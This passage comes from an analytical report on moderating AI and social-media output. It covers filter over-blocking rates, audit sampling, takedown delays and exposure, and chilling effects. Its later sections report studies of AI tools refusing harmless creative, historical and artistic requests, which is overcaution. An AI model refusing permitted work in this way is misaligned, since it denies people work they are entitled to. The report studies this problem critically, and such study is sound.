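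The base-rate problem applies to these rates too, although they look low. If one video in a hundred broke the rule on violence, only about 24% of the blocks under that rule would be correct. The true share might be higher, because the harmless videos in the test came from prompts meant to cause trouble, and the filters probably make fewer mistakes on videos from ordinary prompts. But the figures cover only the output filter. Sora also had a prompt filter, which may have refused other harmless requests before the app made any video.

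The over-blocking figures also depend on OpenAI's rules, which determine whether a block counts as an error. Sora did not make videos of public figures from text prompts, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had agreed to appear. Blocking a satirical sketch about a president would therefore count as correct. OpenAI also applied stricter thresholds to the public feed, which it wanted to keep suitable for teenagers, but the card has no separate error rates for the feed.

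Outsiders can no longer compare these figures with the original app. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora to focus its staff and computing power elsewhere (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). According to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product became unavailable on April 26, 2026. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that by mid-October there was talk of bringing it back.

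OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 using only prompts meant to produce violations. It counted every block as a success, even though some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures. OpenAI includes religious satire in a mixed category of content that its safeguards should catch. The safeguards blocked 23.9% of the prompts in this category for one of the tool's two models. Religious satire is lawful in many countries, so a free-speech group might count some of these blocks as errors.

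### A ceiling on refusals in China

A developer could pass most safety tests by making its model refuse nearly everything. China's national standard for generative AI services reportedly guards against this by capping refusals at 5% of the test questions that a service should answer. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on November 1, 2025.

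The ceiling may not be strictly binding. "GB/T" denotes a recommended standard, and the methods for assessing a service are in an annex marked as informative, which means guidance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*. In the introduction, the centre says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

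The effect of a 5% ceiling also depends on who decides which questions a service should answer. In the audit by The Future of Free Speech, only the models from Alibaba and DeepSeek refused requests for arguments, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. If the test treats these as questions to refuse, a model could refuse them all and stay under the ceiling. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, would count the same refusals as over-blocking.

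### Lawful comments that disappeared

Removal after publication also stops legitimate material, and outsiders can sometimes detect this by saving posts and checking later which have gone. The Future of Free Speech saved and rechecked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in June and July 2023. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were lawful. The first two columns of figures below come from *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the study's data. The last column is the product of the first two.

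| Country and platform | Comments that vanished | Lawful share of vanished comments | Lawful vanished comments as a share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.6% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Germany, YouTube | 11.5% | 98.9% | 11.4% |
| France, Facebook | 1.2% | 92.1% | 1.1% |
| France, YouTube | 7.2% | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.5% | 94.6% | 0.5% |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.1% | 94.6% | 3.9% |

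The share of vanished comments that were lawful was highest on Facebook in Germany, but few comments vanished there. That share was lowest on YouTube in France, where the proportion of comments that vanished was about ten times as high as on Facebook in Germany. The last column is the closest to an over-blocking rate and is better for comparison with the error rates of filters.

Even so, the last column probably overstates wrongful removal. Truong and colleagues note that the vanished comments include any that commenters deleted themselves. A lawful comment may also break a platform's own rules, as spam often does. In the EU's database of moderation decisions, platforms classify more than 99% of the content they act on as a breach of their terms, not as illegal. The comment study therefore cannot show whether removal makes more mistakes than filtering. To find out, researchers would need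 to apply both methods to similar material under the same rules.

### Auditing a filter in use

An operator can measure over-blocking by drawing a random sample of blocked outputs from its own records, mixing in some published ones, and having people judge them all against the written rules. The reviewers should not see the filter's verdicts, which might influence their own.

The Oversight Board followed a similar procedure to check the software that sorted its 13,524 responses into refusals and answers. Two people judged each of 390 responses without seeing the software's decision or each other's. Their agreement was 0.964 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the software matched the final human judgement 97% of the time. Reviewers of an AI bot's posts will probably agree less often, because recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a joke is harassment.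 If they often disagree, the operator may need to clarify the rule before adjusting the filter.

A modest sample is enough to estimate over-blocking. In the example at the start of this section, the filter blocked 10,940 outputs. A random sample of 400 of them would contain about 365 legitimate ones, give or take 11. From this, the operator could estimate that the filter had wrongly stopped between about 9,700 and 10,300 outputs, an over-blocking rate of 0.97% to 1.03%.

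Missed violations are much harder to count, because they are hidden among the published outputs. The filter missed only 50 violations among 989,060 outputs, so a random sample of 4,000 would probably contain none. Stratified sampling can help. The operator divides the outputs into groups, or strata, by the score the filter gave them, and samples more heavily where violations are likely. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ outputs, and reviewers find *k*ₕ violations in a sample of *n*ₕ, the estimated total is the sum over all strata of

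*N*ₕ × *k*ₕ / *n*ₕ.

Wei and colleagues tested this method in simulations and on part of Reddit, and found that estimating recall took much less effort than with simple random sampling.

Suppose 40 of the 50 missed violations are among the 10,000 published outputs that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers check 2,000 of those outputs, they should find about eight violations, each representing five, which gives the correct total of 40. The other ten violations are scattered among 979,060 outputs with low scores. A sample of 2,000 from this group would probably contain none of them, and the filter's estimated recall would be 96% instead of the true 95%. But if reviewers found one, it would represent about 490 violations, and the estimate would fall to 64%. The operator should therefore publish a margin of error with any such estimate. It should still sample the low-scoring outputs,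 because they may contain the kinds of violation that the filter fails to recognise.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when violations are rare. If they wrongly judged 1% of the 4,000 published outputs to be violations, they would report about 40 false violations, compared with eight real ones. A second person should check every apparent violation before the operator counts it.

Requests that a prompt filter refuses must be assessed separately because there is no output to judge. The operator can ask reviewers whether the request itself broke the rules, or generate the missing output privately with the filters off, much as OpenAI did when it tested Sora. The operator also has to decide how to count repeated attempts. A user who rewords a harmless request three times before the bot accepts it has been wrongly refused three times but does get an answer, so an error rate per attempt would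 look worse than one per user.

Complaints are not a good substitute for sampling because many people never appeal. That also limits what we can learn from disputes over Content ID, YouTube's copyright filter.

An overall rate can also hide unequal treatment. In the opening example, suppose a tenth of the legitimate outputs are in a dialect that the filter handles badly. It might wrongly block 2.8% of those and 0.8% of the rest, and the overall rate would still be 1%. Operators should therefore report rates by language, dialect and topic. If a language accounts for 1% of blocks, a random sample of 400 blocks will include about four in that language, so the operator needs to draw a separate sample for each group. The two chatbot audits provide no evidence about differences between languages, because all their prompts were in English.

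## Removing after publication: how much harm is already done

Removal starts when the platform's software flags a published output or a person complains about it. A reviewer or another program then checks it against the platform's rules and sometimes national law. If the output breaks either, the platform deletes it everywhere or hides it in the countries where it is illegal. Finally, someone has to search for copies, often the person the output has harmed.

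Every stage of removal takes time, so the measured delay depends on which stage it is counted from. Suppose a bot posts a false accusation on March 1. The person it accuses finds the post on March 20 and complains, and the platform deletes it on March 21. The delay since the complaint is one day, but the takedown delay, which is counted from publication, is 20 days, and readers could see the accusation throughout that time.

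Platforms usually report how long they took to act after a complaint. According to Truong and colleagues, most platforms' 2024 reports under the EU's Digital Services Act gave a median time of under 24 hours from notification to action. The same researchers found takedown delays of weeks or months in the EU's database of moderation decisions. They conclude that much of this delay occurs before anyone detects or flags the content.

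The type of complaint can matter as well. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of fictional people to X. They reported 25 as copyright infringements, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity, and X removed none in three weeks. US law now requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, but that period also starts only when the platform receives a valid report.

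Qiwei Li, who led the experiment, points out that victims have to search for the images, document and report them, and start again when they reappear on another site. Reposting can also make a platform's removal policy ineffective. When Facebook removed misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, engagement with such content did not fall, according to CIDRAP's *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*. The researchers thought this was probably because users could repost deleted material and groups could promote each other's posts.

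### How quickly people see a post

The share of the audience that sees a post before removal depends on the takedown delay and on how quickly views accumulate. A simple model uses the half-life, the time in which a post gets half of all the views it will ever get. If the half-life is *h* hours and the remaining views keep halving at the same rate, the share of views that come before removal at time *t* is

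1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) lists half-lives for several platforms, taken from the consultant Scott Graffius. The table applies the formula to four of these platforms.

| Platform | Half-life | Seen if removed after 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | 25% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
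| Facebook | 105 minutes | 6% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 0.6% | 3% | 56% | 99.7% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 0.1% | 0.3% | 8% | 42% |

In this model, deleting a post after 24 hours would prevent 92% of its views on YouTube and almost none on Twitter.

The half-lives are uncertain, especially for Twitter. Graffius counts engagement, such as likes and comments, and combines data from many sources, including commercial ones. His latest update, *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (2026), gives 52 minutes for X and 86 minutes for Facebook. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) counted views of about 5,000 tweets and found a median half-life of about 80 minutes. At that half-life, 41% of views would come in the first hour instead of 82%. But views per second peaked on average only 72 seconds after posting, before almost anyone could complain.

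The formula also underestimates how many people see a post late. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, tracked engagement with news providers' Facebook posts. Posts took a median of three hours to get half their engagement, and 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*. With a half-life of three hours, the formula would put more than 99.99% within 48 hours. One likely reason is that half-lives vary, and posts with longer ones keep attracting readers after interest in the others has faded.

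Schneider and Rizoiu's own model allows for this. It uses a power law, under which reactions to a post decline quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The share of direct reactions that come before removal is

1 − (1 + *t*/*c*)^(−*θ*),

where *c* is a short waiting time, which they set at 30 seconds, and *θ* determines how fast interest fades. A half-life of 24 minutes corresponds to a *θ* of about 0.18. By this formula, 57% of reactions come within an hour, 76% within a day and 83% within a week. Removing a tweet after a day would therefore still prevent about a quarter of the direct reactions to it, whereas the simpler formula says it would prevent almost none.

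Removal can also prevent further posts that a harmful post would have provoked. Let *n* be the average number of new harmful posts that each one directly generates. If *n* is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *n*) posts, including the first. Schneider and Rizoiu estimated *n* from tweets with two hashtags. For #climatescam it was typically 0.75, which gives an average chain of four posts. Deleting each post after 24 hours would lower *n* to about 0.65 and shorten the chain to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, *n* was only 0.44, and the reduction would be 13%.

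Removal after a day is therefore more useful against posts that provoke many others. But the calculation assumes that the platform finds every harmful post in the chain on time, and that harmful posts spread like other posts with the same hashtag. It also counts posts, not the people who see them.

### Takedown delays in the EU's records

Platforms must send the EU's database a record of each moderation decision, including the dates when the content appeared and when the platform acted. Truong and colleagues used the 2024 records in which five platforms said they had removed content because it was illegal. They assumed that a post has the same chance of removal each day, so the share still online after *t* days is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the mean takedown delay. The last column of the table uses this formula.

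| Platform | Records | Fitted mean delay | Removed posts still online after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 0.7% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 38% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 71% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 80% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 90% |

The researchers call these delays optimistic because the formula gives little weight to posts that stayed up for an exceptionally long time. A platform's average can also hide large differences between types of content. Copyright violations account for 92% of YouTube's records and had a mean delay of 276 days, compared with 12 days for hate speech. On TikTok, the mean was one day for content endangering children, six for non-consensual intimate images and 54 for fraud.

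The researchers simulated a network of 10,006 accounts with about 1.8 million follower links, based on Twitter data, to estimate how these delays affect exposure. At each step, an account can post something new, reshare something from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. One post in a hundred is illegal, and a small group of accounts produces most of these. When the platform removes a post, that post disappears from every feed.

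The team ran the simulation 70 times without removal and 70 times for each delay it tested, from two hours to 739 days. It measured prevalence, the illegal share of the posts in people's feeds, and two forms of exposure: how many times users saw illegal posts and how many users saw any. When the mean delay was less than about nine hours, removal reduced all three measures by 95 to 100%. At one day, it reduced exposure by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on prevalence. The fitted delays for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube all exceed 46 days.

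The results changed little when the researchers varied the amount of illegal content, the number of accounts producing it and the structure of the network. But I doubt that nine hours is a safe target for a fast platform. The simulation appears to advance one day at a time, since it uses daily averages for each account's activity and measures delays in days. The share of illegal posts lasting less than one day would be 93% with a mean delay of nine hours and 63% with a mean delay of one day. These shares are close to the reported reductions in exposure, so the results for short delays may largely reflect the simulation's one-day steps.

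The half-life model gives a much less favourable estimate. If removal times vary as Truong and colleagues assume, the average share of views that removal prevents is

*h* / (*h* + *τ* ln 2).

With the 80-minute half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues measured, removing content after a mean delay of nine hours would prevent only about 18% of views. Preventing 95% would require a mean delay of about six minutes.

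The database has weaknesses too. Platforms fill it in themselves and need not assess whether content is illegal, so they may classify the same material differently. Truong and colleagues excluded X because its records looked suspicious. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), another audit of the database, found that X reported a delay of exactly zero and that some of Facebook's actions consistently came a month after publication, which may have been because posts were reviewed in batches. Long delays also occur outside this database. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that country-specific moderation services on the social network Bluesky took days to weeks to label posts for hiding in Turkey and Brazil, and nearly a year for a few posts in Germany.

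The simulation also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, and it shows users only posts shared by accounts they follow. If illegal posts are more engaging, late removal prevents even less than the results suggest. Recommendations from outside a user's network could also spread illegal posts faster, but the simulation does not test this.

### What removal prevented on Facebook

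Two studies estimated how much engagement Facebook prevented by removing real posts. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) used daily records of posts from 2,551 US news publishers and commentators around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. They identified 10,811 posts that had disappeared and used the posts that stayed up on the same page to estimate how much engagement each would have received, with separate estimates for viral posts. When they tested the method on 10,000 posts that were still online, the predicted total engagement was within about 5% of the actual total.

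In the three weeks before the riot, posts received 90% of their total engagement within 30 hours of publication. The median removed post was last seen online 21 hours after publication, and removal prevented only 21% of the predicted engagement. After the riot, Facebook announced stricter rules and began to remove older posts. In this period, removing posts more than 30 hours after publication prevented just 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

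A few viral posts accounted for much of the exposure. Before the riot, only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they received 45% of the engagement with removed posts. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained an average of 1,583 reactions, comments and shares, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary post. Yet viral posts typically stayed up three hours longer. An operator that can review only some outputs should therefore start with those spreading fastest.

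The researchers could not see who had deleted a post or why. They argue that Facebook was responsible for most removals, partly because the timing was similar across pages. They checked each post only once a day, so a post may have stayed up for almost a day after they last saw it. Removal may therefore have prevented less harm than they estimated. But they would have missed many posts that Facebook deleted within hours, and all those it blocked before publication. The study therefore measures how well removal worked for posts that Facebook's earlier checks had missed, not how well its moderation worked overall.

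In the summer of 2023, Edelson and colleagues collected new data on over 2.6 million posts from 17,504 news and entertainment pages. They checked more often than in the earlier study, every six hours for English-language pages and every two hours for Ukrainian and Russian ones. Removal prevented between 24% and 30% of the predicted engagement, slightly more than in the earlier study. But most of the removed posts were some form of spam, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly Facebook removes harassment or defamation, which usually need more judgement.

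Both studies also leave out harmful posts that Facebook never removed, which may be the majority. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter was no more likely to remove hateful tweets with high engagement than those with low engagement.

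Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a better system, in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much engagement they get in the first ten minutes, and people review those at the top. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, this system would prevent an average of only 24.5% of exposure to hate across six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Edelson and colleagues' result for Facebook is close to 24.5%, but the Facebook studies measured the effect of delay, whereas the main constraint in this simulation is the number of reviewers.

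In both measurements and simulations, removing posts after several days or weeks prevents very little exposure. The results differ for removal after one day. Goldstein and colleagues found that it prevented about a fifth of engagement on Facebook, while Truong and colleagues estimated from a simulation that it prevents about 60% of exposure. Part of the gap may arise because the two studies measure different things and the simulation includes posts that the platform removes almost immediately. But for a fast feed, I would trust the Facebook measurements more.

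### How other users respond to a removal

Estimates of prevented engagement assume that nothing else changes when a post disappears. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption about banning accounts. They extended the simulator that Truong and colleagues used, then fitted it to 819,952 posts and reshares about COVID-19 vaccines by Italian Twitter users. On day 186 of a 306-day simulation, they banned the five accounts that a ranking method identified as the worst spreaders of low-quality content.

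The researchers compared banning accounts during a simulation with deleting the same accounts' later activity from a finished simulation without a ban. With the most effective ranking method, deletion lowered the low-quality share of daily activity by 7.5 percentage points, but a ban lowered it by only 5.9 points because the remaining users reshared low-quality posts from other sources instead. This resharing erased about 21% of the predicted benefit, and about 12% with the second-best method, although the evidence for the 12% figure was borderline.

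Deleting individual posts might provoke a similar response, but the study did not test that. The response matters less when the aim is to protect a particular person. If a platform removes a humiliating picture and users share an unrelated rumour instead, the person in the picture still benefits.

The simulation cannot show how quickly a platform needs to act, because the first reshare of a simulated post typically came after 4.9 hours, compared with about six minutes in the real data. Simulated users also cannot create new accounts, so a banned spreader cannot return under another name.

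### An AI account that posts in volume

All of these studies concern posts by people and organisations, or simulations based on them. Their findings about how quickly an audience sees a post probably apply to AI accounts too, because the speed depends largely on the platform. There may be much more time to remove a post from an AI agent's own blog than from a bot's X account before most of its audience sees it. Graffius estimates the half-life of a blog post at about two years. By the simple formula, a blog post removed after a month would have received only about 3% of its eventual views.

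The findings about delay are harder to apply. A bot's operator has a record of everything the bot has posted, so one complaint can help the operator find all the other outputs with the same fault. But thousands of replies with few readers each could together cause considerable harm without any of them going viral or drawing a complaint, and a system that reviews the fastest-spreading posts first would miss them.

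The sooner an operator switches off a faulty bot, the more harm it prevents. As an invented example, suppose the bot posts 100 abusive replies an hour. Each reply would eventually get 50 views, which arrive with a half-life of 80 minutes. The table shows what happens if the operator stops the bot and deletes all its replies at the same time.

| Bot stopped after | Abusive replies posted | Share of their views before deletion | Total views |
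|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 22% | 1,100 |
| 6 hours | 600 | 69% | 20,800 |
| 24 hours | 2,400 | 92% | 110,400 |

Waiting six hours instead of one multiplies the views by about 19, because the bot posts six times as many replies and people have more time to see each one. If moderators delete each reply six hours after it appears but leave the bot running, each reply still gets about 96% of the views it would have had if left up. The abusive replies then receive almost 4,800 views for every hour the bot runs.

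Outsiders may struggle to measure the harm done before removal. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a study of the tools that platforms offer researchers for getting data, found that between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts were no longer accessible within weeks, including some that had reached large audiences. Meta's tool may also omit new accounts and their posts for up to four days, by which time a bot could have posted thousands of times. Truong and colleagues want platforms to report when they detected or learned of each item and how many people had seen it. A bot's operator could save both figures, along with the publication and removal times, whenever it deletes a post.

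## How blocking and removal affect legitimate writing

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful expression because they expect someone to block, remove or punish it. It is a change in people's behaviour, whereas over-blocking is an error in the check, and either can occur without the other. A cartoonist whose request a bot wrongly refuses may try again the next day, while another who hears about the refusal may never make a request. An operator can count the legitimate outputs that its filter stops, but not the ones that people never request because they fear a refusal.

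A chilling effect can make a filter look better. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 of 100,000 legitimate requests, and all 1,000 come from horror writers, who make 5,000 requests in total. If the horror writers then make half as many requests, the filter wrongly blocks 500 of the remaining 97,500, and its over-blocking rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

Researchers can look for signs of a chilling effect, such as fewer attempts to post, altered wording and people leaving the platform. *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), which concerns how people react to estimates of the privacy risk in a Reddit post, classifies not posting, deleting a post and leaving the platform as extreme self-censorship, and editing the risky parts as moderate. But people also post less when they are busy, and some of what they drop may have broken the rules. To show a chilling effect, researchers need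 to compare these people with similar people who did not face the check, and separate legitimate writing from writing that broke the rules.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2022) argues that people who are uncertain about a situation follow the social norm, which sometimes means saying nothing but more often means saying something more conventional. *The Conforming Effect* (2015) had already used social psychology to make a similar argument about surveillance. It also describes courts and legislatures as divided over whether, and how far, surveillance chills speech.

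In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, Karen Levy finds Penney's argument persuasive and thinks it raises new empirical questions, presumably including whether the pressure to conform affects everyone equally. A more basic weakness is the lack of systematic evidence, which Penney acknowledges. Operators could still test his theory's prediction that a vague refusal discourages more legitimate writing than a specific one, because it leaves people less certain about what they may do.

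### Wikipedia editions that began to check edits first

The closest comparison of checks before and after publication comes from Wikipedia. On most of its language editions, an edit appears immediately and other editors can reverse it later. Some editions installed FlaggedRevs, which holds edits by unregistered and new users until a trusted volunteer approves them. Until then, readers see the last approved version of the article.

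Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 Wikipedia language editions for a year before and a year after each one introduced prepublication moderation. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and tests whether the level or slope shifts afterwards. They treated an edit as low quality if another editor reversed it. To keep the largest editions from dominating the results, they measured each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much an edition's monthly figures normally vary.

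The table shows the immediate changes, in standard deviations.

| Editors | Reversed edits that the public saw | All reversed edits | Share of edits reversed | Total edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an account | −1.78 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.63 |
| First-time, with an account | −1.76 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Returning, with an account | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| All editors | −1.27 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

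Readers saw far fewer bad edits, which was the purpose of the system. The share of edits that other editors reversed did not change significantly in any group, so there is little sign that contributors took more care because their work would be checked.

The main evidence of a chilling effect is the drop in edits by people without accounts. Tran and colleagues consider it inconclusive because they tested many hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and they report that the drop does not meet their stricter significance threshold. However, they give a p-value of 0.003 and a threshold of 0.00625, so by their figures the drop does meet it. The drop probably includes legitimate edits as well as vandalism, because the share of reversed edits in this group hardly changed.

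First-time editors with accounts made as many edits as before, possibly because they could eventually earn automatic approval, which takes at least 300 edits on German Wikipedia. People without accounts could never earn it.

The system had little effect on whether newcomers came back. Before the change, about 67% of registered newcomers whose first edits were never published returned within 60 days, and the system reduced this rate by 2%. According to the coefficients in the researchers' model, registered newcomers whose first edits were published were as likely to return as before.

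These averages combine Wikipedia editions with very different review times. An edit by someone without an account waits a median of two hours for review on German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on Russian Wikipedia. The study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed smaller losses. It also had no comparison group of editions that never adopted the system.

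A filter on an AI bot could have a smaller chilling effect than FlaggedRevs because the bot's users learn the outcome within seconds, while Wikipedia's contributors may wait for days. But the effect could also be larger, because the filter may block a good output permanently, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can still publish a good edit after a delay.

### What people did after Facebook deleted a comment

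*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) examines 412 million comments that US adults posted on Facebook in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement. It hid comments that scored above one threshold from the default view. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, the software immediately deleted it and warned the person who posted it. Because these deletions happened almost without delay, their effects may resemble those of a pre-publication filter.

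The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it, so if their authors behave differently afterwards, the deletion is the likely cause. The threshold was not absolute, because Facebook could delete a lower-scoring comment after a user reported it, and other systems could spare a higher-scoring one. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of a deletion as

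(*Y*₊ − *Y*₋) / (*D*₊ − *D*₋),

where *Y* is the average number of comments an author writes afterwards, *D* is the share of comments deleted, and the signs mean just above and just below the threshold. As an invented example, suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70% and lowers the average number of later comments from 13 to 11. The estimated effect of each deletion is then four fewer comments.

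The next table gives the results for people who had not recently broken the rules. Each row covers the whole period since the deletion.

| Days since deletion | Change in comments and posts written | 95% confidence interval | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 | −9.3 to −2.2 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 | −9.4 to 1.5 | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 | −10.1 to 6.1 | −0.19 |

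Users just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the first week, and a deletion reduced that by 4.6, or roughly a third. Facebook would have hidden or deleted only about 0.12 of those 4.6 comments. The rest would have stayed up, which looks like a chilling effect, although some of them may have continued the same quarrel.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting, because the drop in violations lasted while the drop in comments faded. It is plausible that the drop in comments faded, but uncertain, because the data are still consistent with a loss of ten comments per person after 28 days.

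Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its author did next. Perhaps many authors never noticed, since a hidden comment came with no deletion warning. If so, an operator could reduce the chilling effect by blocking silently, but users would then be unable to correct a mistake or complain about it.

The study also does not distinguish correct deletions from wrongful ones, though wrongful deletions might discourage people more. Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden already, so the study compares deletion with hiding, not with leaving a comment alone.

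### Advice before a post appears

Some platforms advise people while they write. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested such a feature with 97,616 users in 33 Reddit communities (*Post Guidance for Online Communities*, 2024). Moderators set rules that the software applied to each draft. In a question-and-answer community, for example, it could block a post whose title lacked a question mark and explain why. The researchers randomly gave the feature to half of the users and followed everyone for 28 days.

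| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

Users with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but about 5% more of their posts survived. Some users probably corrected posts that moderators would otherwise have removed, while others abandoned posts that might have been acceptable. The experiment does not show how many legitimate posts users abandoned, but it found no significant change in how often they visited or contributed.

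Among users who submitted a post, moderators removed about 18% more posts from those who had guidance than from those who didn't. The researchers suspect that some users relied on the guidance to get around the rules, changing their wording just enough to avoid the automatic checks. An AI operator that explains exactly which word caused a block would face the same problem.

Twitter tried a gentler method in 2021. Before a user sent a reply that its software rated as offensive, a message asked whether they wanted to edit it, delete it or send it anyway. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a randomised test with 219,052 users. They sent 69% of these replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over six weeks, users who could receive the message sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, but their total number of replies did not fall.

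This is good evidence that a warning need not reduce participation, though all three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 became less offensive, three became more offensive, and another 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Some people adopted more conventional language, as Penney's theory predicts, but the warning seldom interrupted acceptable writing. In a sample of replies that would trigger it, annotators judged 95% to be toxic.

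A bot could use the same approach for borderline requests by explaining the concern and inviting the user to revise. This would do little to prevent serious harm, because most Twitter users who saw the message ignored it.

### Writers whose requests an AI tool refuses

The evidence on AI tools is much weaker. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that researchers have studied over-moderation of generative AI less than under-moderation. Most accounts of how refusals change people's behaviour are self-reported.

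The largest collection, assembled by Gao and colleagues, comes from Reddit. They searched communities about AI tools for words such as "censor" and "ban", found 1,123 relevant posts up to October 2024, and analysed 130 of them and their 3,839 comments. The posts concerned six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney.

Users reported that AI tools refused requests for horror and fantasy stories, romance, historical and educational material, autobiographies and jokes. One wanted a portrait but could not use the word "headshot", apparently because of its violent meaning. Another asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the tool withheld one of the four pictures. Some of these complaints match outside tests. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), for example, documents frequent blocking of prompts for artistic nudity.

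Many users reworded their requests, and one complained of having to redo a message ten times to find the words that triggered the filter. Others used jailbreaks to get harmless requests through. One user of ChatGPT's image tool described "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything", and eventually stopped using it. This is a chilling effect, because the user gave up ideas before any filter had assessed them.

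Users also complained of getting bland or cheerful stories when they had asked for something darker. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how developers train models, not to filters. The blandness resembles the conformity that Penney describes, except that the model makes the text more conventional and the writer only has to accept it.

These accounts show that the effect exists but not how common it is. People are more likely to post about a refusal that annoyed them, and the search terms favoured complaints, but people who gave up may never have posted. Researchers also could not check whether every request was as harmless as its author claimed, and some of the tools have changed greatly since 2024.

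No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many writers avoid a subject because of AI filters. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which comes close in method, showed 22 creative writers refusals of ordinary requests that AI tools would normally accept, to see whether a refusal could make writers reflect on their reliance on AI. It recorded the writers' reactions, which cannot show what they would avoid in everyday work.

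An operator could get much better evidence by copying the design of the Facebook study. It could compare users whose requests scored just above its filter's threshold with users whose requests scored just below it, by counting the legitimate requests each group made on the same subject over the next month. A lasting gap would indicate a chilling effect, and the operator would not have to rely on anyone's memory or willingness to complain.

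### Whether notice, reasons and appeals help

There is fairly good evidence that explanations help people follow the rules. Katsaros and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, which found that Reddit users given a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. They also cite Tyler and colleagues, who found a similar benefit when a platform taught people its rules in the week after a removal. Another study by Jhaver and colleagues, cited in the Reddit guidance paper, found that users who thought a removal was fair were more likely to post again.

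Only the last finding directly concerns the chilling effect, and it may not be causal, since people who accept a decision may be more committed to the community anyway. Better compliance is not always a benefit. If a filter wrongly blocks a medical illustration and explains that nudity is forbidden, the illustrator may obey by dropping a legitimate subject. An explanation therefore helps most when the user can also challenge it or find an acceptable alternative.

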